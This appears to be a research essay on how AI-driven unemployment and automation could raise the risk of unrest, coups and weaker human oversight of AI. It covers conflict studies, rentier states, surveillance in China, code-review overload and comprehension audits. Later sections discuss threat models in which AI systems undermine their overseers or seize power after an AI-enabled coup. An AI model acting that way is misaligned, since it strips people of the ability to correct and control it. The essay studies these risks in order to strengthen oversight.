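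Workers with bargaining power can resist automation by striking rather than rioting. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and a contract agreed in early 2025 limited the machinery that ports could introduce. Graduates who never get hired, the group that AI seems to have hurt most, can't strike because they have no employer.

### From lost income to civil war

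Studies of armed conflict give the opportunity-cost argument some support, but mainly in places where people are already fighting. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) compared municipalities in Colombia during its civil war. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a fall in the world coffee price reduces wages. When the price fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003, violence rose more in coffee-growing municipalities than elsewhere. The average coffee-growing municipality had about 18% more guerrilla attacks as a result.

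Oil had the opposite effect. It employs few people but brings in a lot of money, and when its price rose, paramilitary attacks increased in the municipalities that produced it. Coffee prices affected violence by changing wages, while oil prices affected it by changing how much money there was to fight over. AI could in principle do both at once, reducing the value of labour as a coffee slump does and enriching whoever controls the machines as an oil boom does.

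The pattern holds beyond Colombia. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments and found that, on average, price changes had no effect on the likelihood of conflict. But higher prices for farm products that need a lot of labour reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it.

However, much of this research does not separate the start of a war from its continuation. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) separates the two, using the export prices of developing countries over about 50 years. It found that price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when large shocks hit high-risk countries. Rising prices did make existing wars shorter and less deadly. The lack of effect on new conflicts is a serious problem for the argument about AI, which depends on unemployment starting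 wars in countries at peace.

Direct evidence on unemployment also fails to support the idea that job loss leads to violence. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) compared local unemployment with insurgent violence in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks on the government and its allies, the opposite of what we would expect if unemployed men were easier to recruit. The researchers suggest that checkpoints and other security measures may have reduced both attacks and jobs, or that poverty made it cheaper for the government to buy information about the insurgents. The study shows that if unemployment does make recruitment easier, the effect was too weak to stand out from everything else happening in these wars. It does not prove that unemployment reduces violence, because the differences in employment between districts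 were not random.

The best evidence that work does make men less willing to fight comes from an experiment in Liberia. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) studied about 1,100 men, mostly former fighters, who were making a living from illegal mining and similar work. The programme offered a randomly chosen group farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies. Fourteen months after it ended, those who had accepted earned about $12 more a month and spent roughly a fifth less time on illicit work. When war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, the men in the programme showed less interest in going to fight there as mercenaries. The effect was largest among men who were still waiting for a cash payment, probably because they would lose it if they left.

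The random selection makes this result much more reliable than a comparison between districts. But these men knew how to fight, had commanders they could contact and lived near a war in which armed groups were recruiting. They were already close to joining, so a few dollars a month could change their decision. We can't infer from the experiment how many unemployed office workers without that background would take up arms.

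### From unrest at home to war abroad

Even if AI caused riots or an insurgency, that would not by itself start a war between states. The usual argument that unrest leads to war is the theory of diversionary war, which holds that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to unite the public behind them. The theory is reasonable, because people often rally around their government at the beginning of a crisis, and a leader who expects to lose power anyway may think a conflict is worth the risk.

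The standard example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The military government faced a severe recession, and large protests took place in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. But in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel examined the decisions behind this invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, and found little evidence that domestic unrest drove either one. Argentina's junta had been planning the operation before the protests and was responding to the dispute over the islands.

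Larger comparisons generally find weak effects or none. *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (Leeds and Davis, 1997) found no consistent relationship between trouble at home and starting disputes abroad in 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988. *Peace Through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. A leader who fears a coup may want to keep the army near the capital, and a defeat abroad could bring down a weak government.

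Leaders who face threats at home may even become more willing to compromise with other countries. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949. China had offered concessions in 17 of them, often when its leaders faced such threats and wanted their neighbours' help. This is a case of offsetting, in which unrest makes war less likely.

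States with long-running rivals may be an exception. Mitchell and Prins (2004), in *Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force*, found that economic trouble was more likely to lead to the use of force when a state had such a rival. A rival gives a leader a plausible enemy and an existing dispute to escalate. If this is right, AI-driven unemployment would be more dangerous in countries such as India and Pakistan than in countries without a rival. It would also mean that rivalry is the main cause of the fighting and that unemployment affects, at most, when it starts.

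Unrest could also lead to war without any leader trying to distract the public, if voters elect someone who wants war for other reasons. In Germany in the early 1930s, for example, mass unemployment helped bring the Nazis to power, and they then started a world war. Yet King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from people such as small shopkeepers and independent farmers, who had suffered in the Depression but were in less danger of unemployment. Other countries with terrible unemployment, including the United States, elected governments that did not start a world war.

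Civil wars also spread across borders, as when rebels take shelter in a neighbouring country, the government pursues them there, or a neighbour sends them weapons. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008), in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, found that countries with civil wars were more likely to have military disputes with other states, and that most of these disputes grew out of the civil war rather than attempts at diversion. This is a more convincing route to international war than diversion, but it requires a civil war first, and the evidence that economic shocks start civil wars is poor.

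Good evidence therefore links job loss to political discontent, which has led to riots in some conditions. The link from discontent to war between states is weak. It may hold for particular leaders and rivalries, but research gives no good reason to expect rising unemployment to noticeably increase the risk of war in most countries.

### How white-collar unemployment could be different

Almost all of these studies concern farm labourers, factory workers or former fighters. AI may instead hurt office workers in rich countries, where civil war is very rare. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found that each $1,000 less in income per person was associated with about 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. The paper attributes this mainly to richer states having better police, better roads and more control over their territory. Mass unemployment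 could weaken these states if it reduced tax revenue, but an unemployed lawyer in France would still face a far more capable state than a Colombian coffee picker did.

The lawyer also has more to lose by turning to violence, including unemployment benefits, savings and a clean criminal record. A 45-year-old with children is also a less likely recruit than a single man of 20. But educated people vote more, know how to organise, and are more likely to live in the cities where governments are based. White-collar unemployment could therefore have large political effects with very little bloodshed.

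The way jobs disappear matters too, since a slow search for work may cause less anger than a mass layoff. A job seeker whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether AI, remote work or a better candidate was responsible, and may never meet others in the same position. Caprettini and Voth found that other jobs nearby made riots less common, and the construction boom around data centres might have a similar effect. But a graduate who spent four years preparing for an office job may not see construction work as an adequate replacement, and on Gurr's and Turchin's accounts that disappointment could matter more than the wage.

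These differences could fade if AI began to replace experienced workers as well. Past automation generally left people with other work to move into, even if it paid less. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, retraining would help far fewer workers, and savings would eventually run out. None of the studies covers a rich country where much of the middle class has permanently lost its ability to earn a living.

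## What citizens lose when states need neither workers nor soldiers

People who could no longer earn a living would lose leverage over their governments as well as their income. Governments have long depended on ordinary people to pay taxes, work and fight, and several theories hold that rulers came to share power partly for this reason. If AI did most of the work and machines did most of the fighting, governments could raise their money from AI companies and would have much less reason to care what anyone else wanted.

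This argument is about how much power people would have left if someone tried to take away their rights. It doesn't depend on the unemployed rioting or any country starting a war.

### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but few people would have trusted the promise. Suppose people can organise a revolt only one year in ten, and that a revolt would be worth 5 units a year to them after its costs. The ruler offers them 10 units a year but has a reason to pay only in the year when they could revolt. They can therefore expect an average of 1 unit a year, and would do better to revolt. If the vote lets them secure 6 units every year, they would do better not to.

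Britain's electoral reform of 1832, which followed the Swing riots, fits this account. The prime minister, Earl Grey, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel (2026) quotes the remark in *Tearing at the Seams?*, in a review of theories about the rise of democracy, but doubts that fear of an uprising was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and modern governments have much better weapons than their people. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

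This is good evidence against the idea that private guns restrain governments, but it bears less on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. A crowd can stop the trains or close a port without guns, and a government may give way to a revolt it could defeat if the losses would be too great. AI surveillance could reduce those losses. But von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous drones may spread to rebels and make governments more afraid of them, though the drones would also reach terrorists.

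### Votes in exchange for military service

Governments may have been more afraid of foreign armies than of their own people. Ticchi and Vindigni argued in *On Wars and Political Development* (2008) that rulers needed ordinary men to fight hard, and that the vote was a believable way to promise them a share of what they were defending. Von Knebel points out that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars.

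*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) helps explain why mass armies rose and declined when they did. It examined the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In the nineteenth century, railways allowed governments to move and supply enormous armies. By the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons had made such armies less useful.

Some governments have stopped needing so many soldiers without taking away voting rights. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, partly because it was drafting men who were too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and didn't take the vote away from anyone. Other groups gained the vote without being expected to fight, as women did in New Zealand in 1893, during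 peacetime.

Voting rights in Britain and the United States have outlasted the military need for voters, perhaps because any party that tried to remove those rights would lose the next election. But both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Democracy can therefore survive the loss of one source of popular power, but these cases don't show what would happen if people lost several at once.

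### States that live on oil

Some governments need little tax from their citizens because they are funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. According to rentier state theory, a government that doesn't have to tax people has less reason to consult them, and it can use the outside income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

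The evidence for this is mixed. Using data from 113 countries, Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed the same countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, AI would damage democracy most where governments captured the profits from it, which now go mainly to private companies.

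Norway is the usual counterexample. It was poorer than its Scandinavian neighbours when it started extracting oil in the early 1970s, but by the 1990s it had overtaken Denmark and Sweden, according to *Escaping the resource curse and the Dutch Disease?*. It remained a democracy throughout. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how Norway used state institutions to bring the oil wealth under political control, including through heavy government involvement in production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large income.

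Norway already had a long democratic tradition and a competent civil service when it found oil. Botswana held free elections before its diamond mines opened and still holds them. But existing institutions don't always survive. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and his government then weakened the courts and other limits on its power.

Norway is also a weaker test than it seems, because the state still needs its people. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the country still drafts soldiers. The Gulf monarchies are closer to the situation AI might create. They give their citizens healthcare, schooling and often a government job, but little political power. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both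 countries, and it obscures the possibility that people could be comfortable but powerless. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies of this kind might be the most stable, because they would be popular.

The Gulf also shows that being needed doesn't guarantee political rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but have almost no say in government. If they complain, the government can send them home and recruit others. Workers have power over a government only if it can't easily replace them, and AI could make far more people easy to replace.

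### How AI could remove several needs at once

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the economy and the state in two ways. They do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because the economy and the state can't function without them. This second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

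In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, wages would shrink as a share of income, and companies would have less reason to produce things for people. The change might begin before AI could do the work. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has little reason to spend years learning it, and a firm that expects the same has little reason to train her. Fewer people would then have the skills to compete with AI.

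Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people grow richer, perhaps through government payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is very rich.

A government that neglects its people's health and education today damages its tax base. A government funded by AI profits would have less to lose from such neglect. Automation would also reduce the number of people it needs to keep order. Even a dictator has to avoid mistreating the families of his police and soldiers too badly, because those forces might overthrow him or stand aside while others did. He would not have that reason for restraint if the forces were automated.

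Attempts to fix one of these problems could make another worse. If the government supported people whom AI had put out of work, it would protect their incomes but leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that we can't count on the state to correct the economy, or on the economy to restrain the state. Their reasoning is strongest if AI replaces people in nearly every kind of work. If it replaced half of all workers, the other half could still strike and pay taxes, and might vote to protect those who had lost their jobs.

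Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse" of countries that have oil or minerals but remain poor or badly governed. They focus on the motives of powerful people, who would gain little from investing in a population whose work they didn't need. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace more senior staff. The recent fall in employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI fits the first step but gives no evidence about the later ones. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the powerful could lose out too, as AI systems came to make decisions that no person understood well enough to change.

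In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides on military automation, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that robotic police and AI surveillance make it easier for a government to seize people's wealth and suppress their protests. But he argues that knowledge workers have some protection, because their work is harder to coerce than manual labor. A government can't easily force an engineer to have a good idea, so it has to offer her something she wants. This protection would last only as long as engineers had better ideas than AI.

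Selfish rulers may also keep democracy because it makes their countries richer. Von Knebel cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. This may be partly because free societies innovate more, and von Knebel suspects that this advantage would fade if AI did most of the innovating. The evidence that democracies innovate more is disputed, so it is hard to say how much democracies would lose.

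### AI-enabled coups

People could also lose their power suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. People who plot a coup normally need many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but AI could do the helpers' work instead. A president might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. An engineer might build a secret loyalty into software that the army later bought. Or the leaders of an AI company might keep its most capable system to themselves and use it to plan a takeover and hack their opponents.

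A coup like this would not in itself be a loss of control, since the AI would be obeying the plotters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by the people who control advanced AI separately from takeover by the AI itself. But such a coup could lead to an AI takeover. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the plotters would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time.

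If so, job loss and automated forces would make a coup easier, and a coup would make loss of control more likely. The claim about loss of control is plausible but is supported only by argument. The claim about coups is easier to examine, because people have stopped many of them.

### Two checks on a power grab

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Germany's senior generals refused to defend the elected government by firing on the rebels. Up to 12 million workers then went on strike and civil servants refused to cooperate, which brought down the coup within days.

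A simple calculation shows why it matters to have two such checks. Suppose that strikes stop a power grab with probability s, that soldiers' refusal to take part stops it with probability r, and that the two are independent. Both probabilities are 0.8. These numbers are invented. The power grab succeeds only if both checks fail:

(1 − s)(1 − r) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Now suppose that AI does the work that strikers would otherwise stop doing, or that machines replace the soldiers.

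| Checks that remain | Chance that the power grab succeeds | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and soldiers' refusal | 4% | None |
| Soldiers' refusal only | 20% | 16 points |
| Strikes only | 20% | 16 points |
| Neither | 100% | 96 points |

The separate rises add up to 32 points, but losing both checks adds 96. The extra 64 points are s × r, the probability that both checks would have worked. In those cases, a country that lost only one check would still have been protected by the other.

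This is the clearest way technological unemployment and automated warfare might compound, because they would remove two defences against the same danger. Adding another independent check doesn't change the ratio. If courts also stopped half of all power grabs, every probability in the table would halve, and so would every rise.

However, strikes and refusals are probably not independent, since soldiers may be more willing to disobey when the whole country has stopped work. In the extreme case, both would stop the same 80% of attempts. Losing one check would then leave the plotters' chance of success at 20%, but losing the second would raise it to 100%. This might explain why ending the draft did democracies so little harm, but another possible reason is that military service had never mattered much to voting rights.

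The result also depends on how strong the checks were to begin with. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), and about half of them succeeded. If two equally strong, independent checks let half of all attempts through, each check alone would stop about 29% of attempts. Losing one would raise the success rate by about 21 percentage points, and losing both would raise it by 50, only slightly more than the two separate rises combined. The compounding is therefore greatest in countries that are now well protected. But most of these attempts took place in poorer countries, and plotters tend to act when they expect to win, so the historical rate is a poor guide to what would happen in France or Japan.

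### When soldiers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped following orders. This may be partly because a campaign's likely success causes defections, since soldiers have an obvious reason to abandon a government they expect to fall.

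Refusal by a few people is not enough to stop a government. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government arrested him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, on the night of 3 June and the following day. Refusal works as a check only if it spreads faster than the government can find replacements, and an automated army would make replacements available immediately.

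Bahrain offers a rough idea of what a force without ties to the public might do. Its royal family is Sunni, most of its citizens are Shia, and the government had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad. When mass protests began in 2011, the security forces stayed loyal. After troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states arrived to support the government, the security forces cleared the protesters from the capital. In Egypt, around the same time, an army of conscripts declined to attack the crowds, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned. The two countries differed in many other ways, and Egypt's generals had their own reasons for wanting Mubarak gone, but the contrast is what we would expect if soldiers find it harder to shoot people like themselves.

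Protest movements were already becoming less successful before AI could have made much difference. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth attributed this mainly to movements becoming smaller and relying too much on street demonstrations and too little on tactics such as general strikes. If strikes are more effective than demonstrations, mass unemployment would take away the tactic that protesters most need to return to.

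### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can weaken popular resistance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest and of government purchases of facial-recognition technology. It used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

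Local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, especially in the following three months, and also more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had acquired more of the technology later hired fewer police officers and gave a larger share of their posts to skilled desk staff. This suggests that AI was already replacing some of the people the state needed to keep order.

It is difficult to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might show more unrest where there was more AI, even if the AI was effective. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with police budgets. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI for the police. AI bought for other government purposes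 made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to reflect only the wealth or technical sophistication of these places.

The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. Two years after a company's first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software products, including products for ordinary customers. Such contracts also made companies three times as likely to begin exporting. This creates a feedback loop in which unrest leads the government to buy AI, the purchases improve the AI, and better AI makes unrest easier to suppress.

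This is strong evidence about local protests, but it doesn't show that facial recognition would save a government from a nationwide uprising. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI. The technology helped human police officers do their jobs, and those officers could still have refused orders.

Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. Some features help governments abuse such systems, including gaps in regulation and the pooling of personal data for law enforcement. The researchers had expected these features to vary greatly with the type of regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. Six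 cases, chosen partly for the public information available about them, can't show how often abuse occurs, but they suggest that a would-be autocrat in a democracy would not have to build a surveillance system from nothing.

### The people whom machines still need

For now, no government could dismiss most of its workers and soldiers and expect to survive. A government with an automated economy and army would still need people to design its chips, run its power stations and repair its drones. Von Knebel notes that skilled workers remain a bottleneck in AI development and countries compete to recruit them. Gartzke points out that mechanising an army has so far increased the amount of thinking war requires.

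The number of people a state needs may matter more than whether it needs any at all. A government that needed only a hundred thousand engineers could pay them very well and neglect everyone else. If the engineers went on strike, it might also manage without them for a while. Air traffic controllers seemed harder to replace than almost any other workers when about 13,000 of them went on strike in the United States in 1981. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work.

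Robots might eventually do the maintenance as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that machines could one day run factories that build more machines, with almost no human labour. But in 2025 they estimated that the world made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, a tiny number compared with the billions of people who work. Until robots can maintain the system, the power to stop it would pass from millions of ordinary workers to a much smaller group of technicians, who might have more to gain from serving the government than from resisting it.

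## How replacing workers thins out human oversight of AI

The technicians who keep automated systems running are among the people most likely to notice when one goes wrong. If employers replace them with AI, or stop training their successors, they could unintentionally make a loss of control more likely.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. The paper uses a method from safety engineering that treats control as a loop. A controller receives information about a process, compares it with an understanding of how the process works, and acts to keep the process within safe limits. For example, a bank manager who oversees loan software has to see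 its decisions, know enough about lending to spot a bad one, and have a practical way to stop it.

Automation could weaken every part of this loop. It could also remove the employees who would speak up if the manager did nothing.

| What automation changes | How this weakens control | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces more work for each human reviewer | People read less of it, or approve it without much thought | Limits on output, or more reviewers |
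| People stop doing the work themselves | They can no longer tell whether the AI did it well | Regular practice without AI, and jobs for beginners |
| Employers dismiss the staff who could take over from the AI | Switching it off would halt the business, so managers delay | Manual backups and shutdown drills |
| AI does the work of employees who might object | Fewer people can refuse an order or reveal a danger | Protection for whistleblowers, and outside inspectors |

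### More work for each reviewer

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software companies, where programmers normally read one another's changes before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

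The total number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the unreviewed share and the total number of changes both roughly tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

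This caused no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. They also took about 20% longer to review an AI-written change than a similar one without the AI label, which suggests that they did not approve everything without checking it. But the reversal rate reflects only faults that somebody notices, and He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss defects and incidents.

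The company was also adding reviewers. AI can evidently overload human reviewers even without job losses, and layoffs would make the problem worse. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same, each would have had three times as much to read, and if it had halved, six times as much.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source developers did not explicitly review most of the changes that people and AI had written together before closing them. Contributors who did not own the code got their changes through faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did, although a cautious project would check those contributors' changes more closely.

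*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. By the end, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before but spread them over more code.

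Neither Bodkin and colleagues nor He and colleagues counted cases in which an AI system acted without permission. To find out whether layoffs lead to a loss of control, researchers would have to compare such incidents at companies that dismissed their reviewers with those at similar companies that kept them.

Some months before one of its test cars crashed in 2018, Uber removed a human check by cutting the number of safety operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone before the crash, and US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. A second operator might have been watching the road, but one crash is not enough to tell how often that would help.

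### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewing an AI system's work does little good if the reviewer can't tell whether it is right. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the rare emergencies that machines can't, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them.

Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill, and the best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical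 reasoning. In the following three months, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

The study was not randomised, and a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. The medical AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. The trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect. It also tested doctors after AI had been withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI for some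 of their patients when their unaided performance fell. Both results would make sense if people pay less attention while AI is usually available and recover once it is gone.

Both studies tested how well doctors worked without AI. Overseeing AI takes a slightly different skill, noticing when it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who abandoned correct judgements because of bad advice from AI. Military operators can also trust their machines too much.

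The same paper separates deskilling from never-skilling, in which AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average.

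Never-skilling may be the most direct link between the job losses seen so far and weaker oversight. Employers in occupations exposed to AI seem to be hiring fewer young people while keeping their experienced staff. A company that hires no junior programmers this year saves their salaries immediately, but it may not discover until the 2030s that it has too few senior programmers to check its AI. Any one company could recruit senior programmers from a competitor, so each has a reason to leave the training to others.

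### When AI builds AI

Weak oversight matters most at the companies that develop AI, because their mistakes can affect the next generation of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

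By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, according to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Claude led a task if it did most of the work after a general instruction while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results, so none of this work was fully autonomous. But a person can approve something without understanding it, and the figure does not measure how good the supervision was. Anthropic measured this itself, and it acknowledged in September 2026 that it had used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

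Some staff admit they are losing track. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Such remarks come from people whose work includes supervising these systems, though the remarks don't show how common the habit is. If a fault in the research software shapes a new model, the company may not notice it, and if it does, it may have to retrain the model to remove the fault.

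Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to prevent this. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. Suppose that staff do not understand a quarter of a company's projects. The chance that auditors find at least one such project in a random sample of 17 is

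1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99.

If staff failed to understand only 5% of projects, the auditors would need a sample of 90 projects to be equally sure. No one has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company, and a company racing its competitors would have a reason to weaken them.

### The cost of switching AI off

An AI system may have a perfectly good off switch that nobody dares to use. Suppose managers think there is a probability p that a system is out of control. If it is, leaving it running will cause damage D. Switching it off costs C whether or not they are right. On average, switching it off is worthwhile if

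pD > C, or p > C/D.

If a faulty AI system would cause $100 million in damage and shutting it down costs $1 million, managers should shut it down once they think there is more than a 1% chance that something is wrong. If they have dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand, so a shutdown costs $20 million, they would do better to wait until that chance reaches 20%.

Overloaded reviewers would make this delay longer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careful review raises the managers' suspicion by one percentage point a day, and hurried review by half a point. With careful review and a cheap shutdown, they act after one day. Hurried review alone would delay them by another day, and a costly shutdown alone by 19 days. Both together would delay them by 39 days, almost twice the sum of the separate delays, because the managers would need more evidence and would receive it more slowly.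 Two effects of job loss could compound in this way.

Companies have faced similar choices after cyberattacks. In 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay a ransom and switched some operations to manual work, at a total cost of roughly $70 million. It could do this only because its workers still knew how to run those operations by hand. Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline in May 2021 after criminals attacked its business computers. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and petrol stations in several states ran dry.

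Colonial's managers acted quickly despite the cost, so dependence on a system does not always prevent a shutdown when the danger is obvious. AI companies also paused some of their work after incidents in 2026. Deciding on a shutdown is harder when the system seems to be working well and there is only a vague suspicion about it.

Backup staff cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight would lose out to competitors that give AI more authority. This is plausible for an online shop, where mistakes cost little, but less convincing for a nuclear power station, because regulators can require every operator to keep trained people on duty.

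### Employees who can refuse

Employees can sometimes stop a project that their managers want. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract. It probably helped that skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. But the programme continued with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

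A more recent example is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026. Such a letter has more force if the company would struggle without the people behind it. They would lose this leverage if AI could do their research, much as citizens would lose leverage over a state that no longer needed them as workers or soldiers.

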